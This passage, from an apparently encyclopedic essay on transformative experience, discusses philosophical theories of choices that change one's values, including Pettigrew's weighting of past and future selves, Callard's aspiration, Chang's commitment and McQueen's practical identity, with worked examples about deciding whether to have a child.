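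Moss could object that the woman may have overlooked the trait that matters. Pettigrew thinks this standard is too strict. It would imply that when much depends on whether it rains, nobody ever knows that rain in the next ten minutes is at least 50 per cent likely, because hardly anyone knows all the causes of rain.

Pettigrew seems to have the stronger argument on the principle, since people act on incomplete statistics all the time and are often right to. But his reply makes the decision depend on the 20 per cent, and the woman may have very little evidence for that number. Pettigrew points out that if her evidence justifies a range of probabilities, she may adopt any one of them and act on it. Orthodox decision theory then permits exactly what the liberal theory permits, which in this example is either having the child or staying childless. The choice is left to her, which in practice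 is not so far from Paul's conclusion.

### Outcomes she has not thought of

All these calculations require the woman to list what might happen, and sometimes she can't. According to Nomy Arpaly, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, much of people's ignorance about new experiences comes from not having thought of certain details. Most people have never considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach. Similarly, a hearing couple may never consider that their child could be deaf, and that ten years later they might socialise mostly in sign language.

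Decision theorists say that a person's awareness grows when she recognises possibilities she had not considered before. It can grow by refinement, when she sees that a possibility she had considered covers several cases, or by expansion, when she discovers one she had not considered at all. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss how to reason about such possibilities in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). Villiger reports that some philosophers regard Paul's problem as an instance of this more general problem.

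A prospective parent who suspects that her list is incomplete could add an entry for "something I have not thought of". Suppose she gives it a probability of 10 per cent and an unknown value *v*, and leaves the rest of her calculation unchanged. The expected value of having a child is then 0.9 × 3 + 0.1*v*, or 2.7 + 0.1*v*, which is more than 2 if *v* is greater than −7. But she doesn't know what the entry contains, so she has no evidence about *v* and the 10 per cent is close to arbitrary. If she later discovers the missing possibility, she will have to adjust her old probabilities to make room for it. One proposal is to keep the ratios between them the same. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general rule, since finding a new possibility can be a reason to think differently about the old ones.

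A defender of fine-graining can partly answer this by listing every numerical value the woman might assign to what happens, which covers even the outcomes she has failed to imagine. She still needs a basis for assigning probabilities to those values. For parenthood, she can use the answers of parents, a great many of whom have already lived through what she failed to imagine. If she asks enough of them, her own blind spots matter much less.

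Awareness growth, in which people discover possibilities they had not considered, also happens outside transformative experience. Investors and governments, for example, face events that nobody had thought of. But this kind of ignorance is not ordinary uncertainty, if that means having probabilities for outcomes one can describe. The claim that transformative choices are no stranger than other choices may therefore be true only because many other choices are also stranger than the textbook examples.

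### How well people predict their changed selves

Paul's claim that people cannot imagine transformative outcomes suggests that they should be worse at predicting how they will feel after such outcomes than after familiar ones. Psychologists can test this by studying affective forecasting, which is predicting one's own future feelings. In a typical study, they ask people how they expect to feel after an event and compare the answers with how people feel once it has happened.

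Mathony and Messerli (2024), in *Transformative experiences, cognitive modelling and affective forecasting*, sorted 84 studies of how well people predict their feelings by whether the event was transformative. They converted each result into a standard effect size and compared the weighted averages of the two groups. They then used an equivalence test to check whether the difference was small enough to ignore, with limits of 0.24 in either direction. The results fell within those limits, so they concluded that people forecast their feelings about equally well for transformative and non-transformative events.

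This counts against Paul's contrast between the two kinds of choice, but it does not show that people forecast transformative experiences well. They might do equally badly at both, and Kauppinen's argument relies on research that found large errors. More importantly, predicting how one will feel is different from predicting what one will value. A woman may correctly predict that as a parent she would be tired, worried and no happier than before, yet fail to predict that she would not give up parenthood for anything. The 6 in the fine-grained calculation stands for how much she would value her life as a parent, which a study of moods does not measure.

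Villiger quotes Havi Carel, Ian James Kidd and Richard Pettigrew, who report that people with conditions ranging from paraplegia to cancer consistently rate their wellbeing higher than healthy people rate it when imagining themselves with the same condition. The healthy people may be unable to imagine the illness, or the patients may have changed what they care about or how they use the scale, and the ratings alone don't show which.

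*The End of History Illusion* (2013), by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about changes in their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared predictions with the reports of people ten years older, so a 28-year-old looking forward and a 38-year-old looking back were describing the same decade of life. Both young and old people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. In a smaller study, people were willing to pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

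Some of this gap may arise because people remember changing more than they did. Some of it may also be reasonable, since a person who expects to change but has no idea in which direction has no better guess than her present values. The study also measured gradual change over a decade and not the effect of any particular experience, so it is better evidence about drifting than about opting. Still, it suggests that a woman who feels sure that a child would not change her values should give that feeling little weight. If anything, this supports Pettigrew, who would have her consult other people's reports instead.

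Psychologists have recently begun to treat transformative decisions as a subject of their own. *The Psychology of Life's Most Important Decisions* (2024), by Shahar Hechtlinger and colleagues, argues that researchers have focused too much on simple gambles and too little on choices such as whether to emigrate or get divorced. It describes such decisions along five dimensions, among them irreversibility, change of self and uncertainty about what the outcome will be like. It also suggests simple strategies, such as breaking the decision into steps and learning from other people's experiences. The paper offers a framework for research and does not measure how accurately people predict their later values. To measure that, researchers would have to ask people before a transformative choice what they expect to value afterwards, then ask them some years later what they do value. Philosophers still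 disagree about whether testimony is enough for a rational choice, and an April 2026 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists the question among the open controversies.

A decision can rest on testimony only if someone is able to give it. A prospective parent can ask millions of parents, and a deaf man considering a cochlear implant can ask people who already have one. The first patients to receive an implant had no one to ask. They could still have assigned a 70 per cent chance to valuing it at 6 and done the same arithmetic, but they would have had no survey to base that probability on.

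## The view that the values of all one's selves should be weighed

Even if fine-graining tells a woman how much she would value being a parent, she still has to decide whether to rely on that valuation or her present one. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that she should use a weighted average of the two.

Pettigrew thinks of a person as something like a university, a lasting body whose members come and go. The members are her selves, each of which is the person as she is at a particular time. Her present self makes the decisions and later hands that job to her next self. Since these decisions affect the other selves, the present self should make them on behalf of the whole group. Economists and philosophers already have methods for combining the judgments of several people, and Pettigrew applies them to the selves of one person.

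He combines the selves' values but not their beliefs. The woman's other selves would have a complaint if she used only her own values, but not if she used her own best estimate of the facts, since they all want the truth.

The rule is to choose the option *a* with the highest value of

V(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *a*) × [α₁U₁(*s*) + α₂U₂(*s*) + … + αₙUₙ(*s*)].

Here *s* is one way that things might go, including how her values would develop, and P(*s* | *a*) is how likely she now thinks *s* is if she chooses *a*. U₁(*s*) is how much her self at the first time values *s*, U₂(*s*) is how much her self at the second time values it, and so on. The weights α₁ to αₙ lie between 0 and 1, add up to 1, and may differ from one *s* to another. If her values never change, every U is the same and the rule is just to maximise expected value.

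Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity slightly more than directing her own work, and the police would give her very little room to direct her own work. She now values being a police officer at 3 and being a conservation officer at 5, but she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. Pettigrew cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi and colleagues suggesting that police training changes recruits' values and doesn't just attract people who were already conformists. If Aneri joins the police, she will come to value being a police officer at 10. If she takes the conservation job, her values will stay the same.

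Suppose she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α. The conservation job then scores 5 and the police score 3α + 10(1 − α). She should join the police if α is less than 5/7, and take the conservation job if it is more. So even if her present self counts for twice as much as her future self, she should join the police, a job that she would now dislike.

### A worked example

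The woman in the two-row table, who was happy without children, faces a similar choice. With her numbers divided by ten, she now values staying childless at 6 and being a parent at 3, but as a parent she would value parenthood at 9. Let *w* be the weight on her present self and 1 − *w* the weight on her later self. If she stays childless, her values don't change, so both selves value her life at 6 and the average is 6. If she has the child, the average is

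3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*.

Having the child scores more than 6 only if *w*, the weight on her present self, is less than one half. If *w* is 0.4, having the child scores 6.6 and she should have it, but if *w* is 0.6, it scores 5.4 and she should not.

Now suppose that, as a parent, she would simply use bigger numbers, so that a parent's 9 is worth only 4.5 on her present scale. Having the child then scores

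3*w* + 4.5(1 − *w*) = 4.5 − 1.5*w*,

which is never more than 4.5. She should stay childless whatever the weights are, even if she gives her present self no weight at all.

Pettigrew gives a geometrical argument for averaging over other ways of compromising. The parent in the table valued childlessness at 4, so the present self's values can be plotted as (6, 3) and the parent's as (4, 9). The weighted averages are the points on the straight line between them. For any compromise off this line, some point on the line is closer to both selves' values, so neither self has a reason to prefer the compromise off the line. This supports averaging, but it doesn't determine which point on the line to choose, or whether the two selves measure value in the same units.

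### How much each self should count

Pettigrew thinks that rationality barely constrains the weights. He offers considerations that a person might reflect on when setting them, and says that the few real constraints are closer to moral requirements than to rational ones. Most of his suggestions come from Parfit's view that the connections between a person's selves often matter more than the fact that they belong to the same person.

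One such connection is sacrifice. Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, giving up time with her friends to practise and to study for a job that would support her. Two weeks ago she stopped caring about music and began to care about physics. Now she has offers from a band and from a university physics course. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew compares Blandine to a student whose late grandmother worked long hours to pay for the family's education and hoped that she would go to university. Nobody would think it silly of the student to consider her grandmother's hopes. Blandine also benefits from sacrifices her earlier selves made, and Pettigrew argues that she may therefore give their values some weight, and that people in her position are sometimes obliged to.

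The comparison is only partly convincing. The grandmother died still wanting her granddaughter to study, whereas Blandine stopped wanting to be a musician. Pettigrew replies that each past self kept its values for as long as it existed, just as the grandmother did. That reply will persuade only those who already accept that a person is a group of selves.

Selves can also be connected by shared memories and beliefs. These connections usually weaken over time, which gives a person some reason to give her distant future selves less weight. But if her weights shift as she gets older, she may swap one option for a second, and later swap the second for a third that is worse than the first. She could avoid this by giving all her selves the same fixed weight at all times. Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires this, partly because it might alienate her from her own decisions.

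Equal weights also have a consequence that Pettigrew finds monstrous. Suppose someone lives in an oppressive society, which she values at 2. She could keep her values and campaign against the oppression, bringing about a society that she would value at 4. Or she could train herself to like the present society, and come to value it at 9. If her past, present and future selves count equally, campaigning scores 4 and learning to like oppression scores (2 + 2 + 9)/3, or about 4.3. Pettigrew therefore suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present ones. He adds that one might give no weight to a self with impermissible values, but points out that this would not help in milder cases, where a person merely seems to have sold out.

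Giving less weight to more distant selves is also meant to stop a later self from deciding the outcome just by wanting something very intensely. If the woman gives her parent self a fixed weight of 0.1, having the child scores 3.6 when the parent values it at 9, but 11.7 when the parent values it at 90. To keep the higher value from reversing her decision, she would have to lower the weight to about 0.03. Pettigrew says that the growing distance and the growing intensity balance out, but that depends on how fast the weight falls, and he does not propose a rate.

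Another difficulty is that the present self sets the weights. Suppose the woman always gives 0.6 to the self she is at the time. Before having a child, she scores parenthood at 5.4 and childlessness at 6, so she stays childless. If she had a child anyway, the 0.6 would go to her parent self, and she would score her life as a parent at 6.6. The disagreement between the two rows of the table recurs as a disagreement about the weights. Pettigrew could say that a company's policy also changes when a new chief executive takes over. That is fair, but the weighted average is then only one self's view of how the group should compromise, and her next self may disagree.

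In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short post written after the book, Pettigrew says more firmly than in the book that a person must give her future selves some weight, because her decision affects them. He compares this to voting against one's own narrow interests for other people's sake. He accepts that the duty leaves largely open how much weight to give. In the worked example, any weight above zero would satisfy the duty, but the decision changes at a weight of one half.

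### Putting two selves on one scale

A utility, like a temperature, has meaning only on a given scale. The usual way to find a person's utilities is to ask which gambles she would accept. Suppose the best outcome is set at 10 and the worst at 0. If she would be equally happy with a trip to Italy or with a 75 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 25 per cent chance of the worst, then the trip has a utility of 7.5. But the 10 and 0 were chosen arbitrarily, so this method cannot show whether a parent's 9 is more than a childless woman's 6.

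Economists have the same difficulty in comparing different people, and Pettigrew considers several of their solutions. One is to stipulate that the best outcome is worth the same for everybody, and so is the worst. He objects that a man could then make his lemon ice cream count for more just by imagining worse tortures. The economist John Harsanyi suggested imagining oneself in each person's position and asking which position one would prefer. This might work for friends one knows well, but Pettigrew doubts that he could do it for himself as a parent, and Paul's argument implies that he couldn't.

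A more promising idea is to look for something whose value stays the same. Aneri prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and joining the police won't change that. But she only gets ice cream as part of a whole life, and as a police officer she would value every life in the police more than she does now. At most, chocolate adds the same amount to a life before and after the change. This would show that the two selves' scales have the same unit, but not that they have the same zero.

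The placement of the zero matters because the parent exists only if the woman has a child. If the same selves existed whichever option she took, moving a self's zero would change both options' scores by the same amount. With a weight of 0.4 on her present self, having the child scored 6.6 and staying childless scored 6. If the parent's zero is two points too high, so that her 9 should be a 7, having the child scores only 5.4, while staying childless still scores 6.

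Pettigrew's own solution, which he calls matching intervals, relies on comparing differences. Suppose that before having a child, the woman valued living in Rome at 8 and living in her home town at 2. As a parent, she might judge that the value she gives parenthood has risen by as much as the difference she used to see between Rome and home. That difference was 6, so parenthood has risen from 3 to 9 on her old scale. A second such judgment, about another outcome, would fix both the zero and the unit. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect people to make these comparisons, because they don't have to detect the absolute strength of their desires.

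People can probably make rough comparisons like this. A father may be sure that he cares more about his daughter than he ever cared about his career. But the woman needs the answer before she has the child, so she has to rely on other parents to remember accurately what they used to value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Paul questioned in 2022 whether meaningful comparisons between a person's selves are possible, and adds that research on how disabled people judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are difficult. The woman also needs a fairly precise answer. With a weight of 0.4 on her present self, she should have the child only if the parent's valuation is worth more than 8 on her present scale. An error of just over a tenth in converting the 9 would reverse the decision.

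### Selves who exist only if they are chosen

The formula leaves out the 4 that the parent assigns to childlessness, because she would not be living a childless life when she held that view. Pettigrew defends leaving such numbers out with an example about two menus. The first starts with a pill that would make him love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then offers the sorbet. The second starts with a pill that would make him hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and then offers the ice cream. He will prefer the ice cream whichever menu he takes, but it still seems obvious that he should take the first and eat something he loves.

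Krister Bykvist had reached a similar conclusion in a 2006 paper, *Prudence for Changing Selves*, which Pettigrew says comes closest to his own project. Bykvist imagines someone who knows that if she marries, she will prefer being single, and that if she stays single, she will prefer being married. On his view, she should compare how much she would value each life while leading it, and ignore how she would value the life she didn't lead. So if she would value marriage at 7 when married, and single life at 4 when single, she should marry, even if as a married woman she would value single life at 8. This seems right, because although she would wish she were single, if she were, she would be worse off by the values she would then have.

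According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher R. A. Briggs gives priority to the preferences a person actually has at some time in her life over those she would have had if she had chosen otherwise, but not to her present preferences over her future ones. This has some appeal, because a parent who never comes to exist has no preferences to frustrate. But which preferences are actual depends on the choice. If the woman stays childless, all her actual preferences favour childlessness, by 6 to 3. If she has a child, her actual preferences are those of both selves, which, counted equally, average 6 for parenthood and 5 for childlessness. So if she considers only her actual preferences, either choice is right once she has made it, and she needs a further principle to decide beforehand.

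One possible principle is that a person has no reason to create a new preference merely so that it can be satisfied. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses views of this kind, which it calls preference-affecting. On its account, they favour satisfying the preferences people have but are neutral about creating satisfied preferences for their own sake, just as some people favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On such a view, the parent's 9 is not in itself a reason to have the child, and the woman would stay childless unless she had some other reason. Pettigrew's formula counts the 9 in full, subject only to its weight. His discussion of oppression suggests that he also has doubts about creating preferences in order to satisfy them, but he responds by giving less weight to selves with distant values, so a new preference loses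 weight for being unlike the old ones and not for being new.

Pettigrew also assumes that a person has the same number of selves however things turn out, and lists this among the simplifications that a complete theory would have to drop. Without this assumption, someone choosing a treatment that would give her ten more years of life would have to decide whether the extra selves make her life better or only change the average.

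In later work, Pettigrew applies his account to nudges, which are ways of steering people's choices without forcing them. A common test of a nudge is whether the people nudged approve of it by their own standards. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that some nudges change people's values, so their approval afterwards may result from the nudge. Pettigrew looks for a better test based on the values of all of a person's selves, though anyone who uses it must also decide how much weight to give values that exist only because of the nudge.

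### One's future self as a third party

Paul's other objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Pettigrew treats a person's future self as somebody else. His formula resembles the ones economists use to combine the preferences of different citizens. But a woman deciding whether to have a child wants to know whether she could live that life as her own, and she can't learn that from a compromise between two sets of preferences.

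Pettigrew thinks the comparison with a group is a good one. He points out that after a great change, people often say "I was a different person then". In the Open for Debate post he adds that the idea is old. David Hume held something like it, and on some readings it also appears in the Buddhist doctrine of *anattā*, which denies that anyone is a single unchanging self. He also mentions feminist philosophers, such as Jean Grimshaw and Seyla Benhabib, who argued that people typically lack the unified self assumed in much liberal thinking about autonomy.

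None of this quite answers Paul. Even if a person is made up of many selves, it may still be true that she should not deliberate as if one of them were a stranger. The philosopher Rebecca Chan makes a related point about Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should try to believe in God because believers may gain infinite happiness. If faith would turn the unbeliever into somebody else, the believer's happiness is no benefit to the unbeliever, and he has no self-interested reason to accept the wager. Similarly, the more the parent is like a third party, the less her 9 can count as a benefit to the woman who is choosing.

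Pettigrew can reply that it still counts as a benefit to someone whom her choice affects, which fits his remark that the constraints on the weights have a moral flavour. But the woman asked what would be good for her, and the weighted average seems to show what would be fair to a group. Those who think that she and the parent are one person in every way that matters can treat the two as the same, though they then have less reason to weigh the parent's values separately.

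Paul's objection is weaker against the claim that a person's later values matter in some way. Someone who ignores them completely will save nothing for a retirement she doesn't yet want. If they do matter, she has to somehow weigh them against her present values, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is widely agreed that this requires comparing them.

### When risk is part of the value

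Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, objects to how Pettigrew measures utilities. The gamble method requires a person to say how much she values getting an outcome for certain. Randell argues that this leaves out part of an experience's value when the risk helps make it valuable. For example, a mountaineer who values climbing Everest does not want to fall, but she wouldn't value the climb in the same way if she could not fall. If she considers how good it would be to reach the summit for certain, she is valuing a different experience.

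Randell thinks that many transformative experiences are like this. A new teacher risks becoming as jaded as some of her colleagues and ceasing to care about her students. She does not want that to happen, but she can take great pride in knowing that she faced the risk and still helped her students. A guarantee that she would never become jaded would change her experience of teaching and perhaps make it less valuable.

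One reply is to include the risk in the description of the outcome, so that the mountaineer values "reaching the summit after a dangerous climb". Pettigrew suggested to Randell a version in which a person assigns values to combinations of acts and outcomes. Randell answers that the description still guarantees that the climber overcomes the danger, and that a danger she is certain to overcome is not a real one. Asking people who have already made the climb does not help either. If their answers include the value of the risk, they cannot have arrived at them by the gamble method, and Pettigrew needs another way to turn them into numbers.

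The objection seems right about mountaineering, but it is less clear how far it extends. Randell accepts that some risks only make an experience worse, such as the dangers a parent fears for a child, and that marrying a partner of many years may involve little risk. Pettigrew also treats the gamble method as a fallible way to measure the strength of desires, much as a thermometer measures temperature, and not as a definition of utility. He could therefore accept that the method gives wrong readings for risky experiences and still keep the weighted average. But he would need a better way to measure desires for those experiences, since his theory is meant for life-changing choices.

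### When the later values are unknown in kind

Pettigrew's method can also be used when the woman doesn't know how much she would come to value being a parent. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the parent would value parenthood at 9 or at 3. If the weights are the same in both cases, having the child scores 3*w* + 6(1 − *w*), or 6 − 3*w*. This is less than 6 if her present self has any weight, so she should stay childless.

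The method is harder to apply when she doesn't know what sort of thing she would come to care about. The first people to receive a cochlear implant, for example, may have had little idea which features of a hearing life would come to matter to them. The verdict of Pettigrew's theory can depend on how finely a person describes the outcomes, so he requires her to describe them in enough detail to include everything that any of her past, present or possible future selves cares about. She cannot do this if some of her possible future selves care about things she has never thought of.

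The weights also depend on what the later self would value. Two possible later selves might both value their lives at 9, though one has come to love a child more than her career and the other has come to enjoy humiliating people. Pettigrew would let the woman give the first a good deal of weight and the second little or none. If she knows only that she will value her new life at 9, she can't tell which self she would become, or how far that self's values would be from her own.

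She could instead consider a range of values. Decision theorists sometimes represent a person's values by a set of utility functions, and treat her as preferring one outcome to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Suppose the woman gives her present self a weight of 0.4 and thinks that the later self might value the new life at anything from −5 to 9. The change then scores between −1.8 and 6.6, and staying scores 6, so this method ranks neither option above the other. Pettigrew leaves open how to combine such sets across selves. The woman must also still be able to describe the outcomes over which the utility functions are defined.

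The method can still give an answer if she gives the unknown self very little weight. If the later self has a weight of 0.1 and her present self still values the change at 3, she should refuse it unless the later self would value it at more than 33. Few changes are likely to be that good on a scale where her present life is worth 6. But she would then refuse almost any change of this kind, including ones she would have welcomed if she had understood them. Pettigrew's reason for giving a later self so little weight is that its values are far from her own, and she does not know whether they are.

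## The view that people can grow into new values for reasons

Under Pettigrew's theory, a woman must estimate what her later self will value and how much those values will differ from her own. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Agnes Callard (2018) argues that people who acquire new values often have more than an estimate to guide them. They already partly grasp the new value and work to grasp it better. Callard calls this work aspiration.

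Callard's standard example is a student who takes a music appreciation class without yet enjoying music. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, names this student Jane and contrasts her with a classmate, Brad. Both want a good grade. Brad would gladly get one without learning to appreciate music, but Jane would refuse a shortcut that didn't also help her appreciate it. Still, she promises herself chocolate to get through a symphony, and she can't explain to her own satisfaction what she expects to gain from the class.

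Jane's reason for listening is surprisingly hard to state. If she says that music is valuable in itself, she claims a love she doesn't have. If she says that she wants the grade, she gives Brad's reason instead of her own. She can't give both as separate reasons either, because then she would sound like someone who already loves music, and it would be odd for such a person to take a beginners' class. Callard argues that Jane acts on a proleptic reason, meaning that she acts with a partial grasp of a value and expects to grasp it better later. Such a reason has a "proximate face", which appeals to Jane as she is now, and a "distal face", which reflects the person she is trying to become. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) adds that someone with such a reason knows that her appreciation of the value is defective and feels the need to improve it.

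Jane may also want to impress people. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard says that the wish to seem cultured can partly motivate an aspirant, but that the aspirant is embarrassed by this wish and is trying to become someone who doesn't need it. Somebody who only wanted to impress his friends could stop listening once they were impressed, but Jane would feel that she had failed if she stopped then.

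Katsafanas doubts that any of this calls for a new kind of reason. He used to hate running, but he liked being outdoors and clearing his mind, so he set out to make himself enjoy it. Running became easier, he noticed pleasures he had missed, and eventually he loved running for its own sake. At each stage, he says, he had ordinary reasons to run, and over time they changed and multiplied. He doesn't think Jane's trouble explaining herself is special either, since people often understand only part of what they are doing, as when they quarrel with a friend. Jane can say that people she respects love music and that she wants to find out why, which is a perfectly intelligible reason.

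Callard rejects accounts that break aspiration into separately reasonable actions, because they leave out what the actions were for. But this dispute matters more to the theory of action than to transformative choice. Callard and Katsafanas both think that Jane can rationally listen to music before she knows what it will be worth to her. Paul's argument requires a well-grounded value for the outcome before the choice is made, and if Katsafanas is right, people regularly act reasonably without one.

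### Serving old values and acquiring new ones

Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, distinguishes aspiration from self-cultivation, in which a person changes herself to serve values she already has. She illustrates both from her own life. Her example of self-cultivation is a visit to relatives in Hungary, where she kept refusing the meat they had cooked and came to think her vegetarianism made her a bad guest. She valued hospitality, so she began to eat meat. Since she thought a good guest enjoys the food, she tried to like it too. Her tastes changed, but she valued hospitality throughout and so knew what the change was for.

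When she decided to start a doctorate in Classics, by contrast, she could have said only something vague about wanting a fulfilling life. She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. Gradually she began to feel grateful to the scribes who had copied the texts and responsible for keeping the texts alive, though she had not reasoned her way to these feelings from anything she valued before.

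Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, Callard holds that valuing something takes more than believing that it is good. A person must also respond to it emotionally, see it as giving her reasons to act, and feel that these responses are warranted. Callard believes that opera is valuable, but unlike her mother she wouldn't cross an ocean to hear it. So a person can decide that she ought to value something without yet valuing it, and she may need years of practice before she does.

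Callard also distinguishes aspiration from ambition and adventure. As she tells Marshall, someone who wants to be president and believes she knows exactly what she would get out of it is ambitious. A young adult who goes to Europe to "find herself" is having an adventure, unless she is looking for something more specific. An aspirant tries to acquire a particular value rather than waiting for values to make an impression on her. By this standard, a prospective parent who follows Paul's advice to have a child in order to discover who she will become is an adventurer.

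### Why the later self sets the standard

Callard develops her boldest claim in answer to a dilemma she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. A person's new values either follow from her old ones or they don't. If they do, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If they don't, she acquired them by accident or through outside influence, and cannot take credit for the change. Either way, she has not created new values in herself.

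The dilemma assumes that the earlier self has authority over the later one, as when a person makes a promise and later has to keep it. Callard gives the authority to the later self. Jane regards her own listening as a poor version of how the person she hopes to become would listen. She hopes that person will approve of her, rather than approving of that person in advance. Her new love of music does not follow from what she used to value, but it is connected to her earlier efforts because they were attempts to love music.

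Callard says her account does not require the future to cause the past. Jane's inkling leads her to study music, and studying leads her to love it. Her later self supplies only the standard by which the studying counts as a success or a failure. A critic might say instead that the value of music guides Jane from the start, without any role for her later self. But Jane pinches herself to stay awake at concerts, which on the face of it suggests that she doesn't care about music. Callard says the pinching counts as a response to music only because Jane is working towards listening without it. That seems right as an account of what Jane is doing, but it doesn't follow that her later self will be right about how good music is.

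### Many small steps

Paul and Ullmann-Margalit both describe a person who faces a choice and must decide whether to let it change her. *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, says that Callard rejects the idea that a person simply decides and the transformation then unfolds by itself. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, explains that Callard instead describes a longer process. Prospective parents daydream about having children, and they watch and play with other people's children to see what being a parent would be like. They may say "let's go for it" at some point, but that comes in the middle of the process. Some aspirations include no such moment, and a person may simply notice that she has been trying for a while to be less spiteful to somebody.

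According to Callard, Paul's argument implies that someone who wants a child and cannot have one is irrational to grieve over it. The grief makes more sense if she has spent years coming to see what a child would mean to her, because she has lost something she partly understood.

In *Expanding transformative experience*, Carel and Kidd (2019) argue that mundane experiences can accumulate to change a person as deeply as a dramatic one. They also argue that even when people choose to change, much is outside their control. For example, a couple can decide only to try to have a child. Even that decision requires contraception, enough money and a relationship in which the woman has an equal say, and almost no women in the past had all of these. Someone wondering whether to flee across a border may not be able to list the possible outcomes, let alone value them.

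Although Carel and Kidd are not trying to criticise decision theory, their examples limit Callard's account as well as L. A. Paul's, because people whose lives are in turmoil have little opportunity to take up a new value and practise it. Some may still manage to do so. Victoria Paul uses Callard's later distinction between transformative revelations and transformative activities to suggest that a patient can experience illness as an activity.

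Gradual change is not always aspiration. Thomason imagines someone who exercises early because she has no other time, starts waking early on other days too, and finds that she gets more work done. Eventually a friend calls her a morning person, which she never set out to be. Like the law graduate who drifted into corporate work, she had sensible reasons at every step. Callard could say that neither was trying to acquire the value she ended up with. Thomason worries that the more conscious effort Callard requires, the fewer real transformations her account will cover. She also worries that academics may overestimate how common such effort is, though nobody in this debate has measured it.

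Small steps also help more with music, which Jane can drop at any time, than with parenthood. Paul could accept everything Callard says about the long process and still ask how a prospective parent should decide whether to take the one step she can't reverse.

### Committing to an option

Ruth Chang holds that making a choice can itself change a person. *Transformative Choices* (Chang 2015) distinguishes choices that lead to a transforming event from choices that transform a person by being made. For example, Mike May, who had been blind for 43 years, chose an operation that partly restored his sight, and seeing transformed him. By contrast, a Hollywood plastic surgeon who chooses to give up her wealth and volunteer in a war zone may become a different person in making that choice, before she acts on it.

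Chang thinks that standard theories can deal with transforming events. The surgeon is a harder case for them, because nearly all of them assume that choosing an option cannot give a person a reason for it. This assumption is well motivated, because if choosing could create reasons without limit, someone could make it reasonable to jump off a cliff just by choosing to jump. The philosopher Jerry Cohen imagined a Mafioso who gives himself a reason to shoot his enemy in the kneecaps just by choosing to do it.

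Chang accepts that choosing can create reasons, but only when the reasons a person already finds in her options don't settle the choice. The person may then commit herself to one option, and her commitment gives her a further reason to choose it. Committing to jump off the cliff gives no such reason, because the reasons against jumping already settle the matter. But if the surgeon's reasons for leaving and staying don't decide between the two, she can commit herself to patients abroad, which makes their needs matter to her in a way that they would not if she had tossed a coin.

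Chang's account is an appealing description of some choices, but it explains less about new values than it may seem to. Callard objects to Michael Bratman's similar view using Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between looking after his mother and joining the resistance. If he already loves both his mother and his country, choosing his mother develops an existing value, and if he cares about neither, the choice is arbitrary. The objection applies at least partly to Chang. Commitment can explain how one thing comes to matter more than another, but it is harder to see how it could make a person care about something that had meant nothing to her.

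Running out of reasons is also different from running out of information. In the earlier example, a woman's evidence put the expected value of having a child between 0 and 3, compared with 2 for staying childless. She can't tell whether her reasons are evenly balanced or whether there is a strong reason in the part of the outcome she can't foresee. If she commits herself anyway, she may be treating her reasons as balanced when she only lacks information.

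### Acting on what one already is

McQueen (2017), in *Choosing to be changed*, starts from the person's present commitments. Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is deciding whether to work in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She cannot know what the work would be like or how it would change her. But she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and these values give her good reason to go, whatever it feels like. Similarly, someone who gives up a football match to sit with a bereaved friend goes because that is what being a good friend involves, without first estimating how much he will enjoy the evening.

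McQueen calls a person's values, roles and commitments their practical identity, and thinks it gives them reasons as long as they endorse it on reflection. McQueen offers this as an addition to Paul's account and accepts that curiosity about one's future self can also be a reason, though often a weak one. Reasons based on practical identity are also easier to justify to other people. If Julia had a husband, he might accept her patients' need for her as a reason, but probably not her wish to find out who she would become.

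Julia is not aspiring in Callard's sense. Callard discusses someone who takes a job knowing that it will make her cynical, because she thinks the good she can do outweighs that harm. Like a self-cultivator, she judges the change by values she already has, and so does Julia. A person's practical identity can therefore justify an act that will change her values without giving her any reason to want the new ones. It is also less helpful when her commitments conflict or when none of them bears on the choice. If a woman has always thought of herself as child-free, and endorses being so, her identity will give her reasons only to stay as she is.

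### Telling a partial grasp from a mistake

A person who thinks she has glimpsed something valuable may be wrong. Callard tells Marshall that nobody can become bad by aspiring, because aspiring is a way of learning about value, and nobody can learn something that isn't true. Thomason explains that, on this view, a would-be gangster can only be ambitious, because being a gangster has no value for him to discover. Thomason finds this too moralistic. Lemmy Kilmister said that his band Motörhead would be the dirtiest rock and roll band in the world, and we can imagine the band working toward that by turning up the amplifiers and practising to play faster. This looks like aspiration, though it is hard to say what was good about it.

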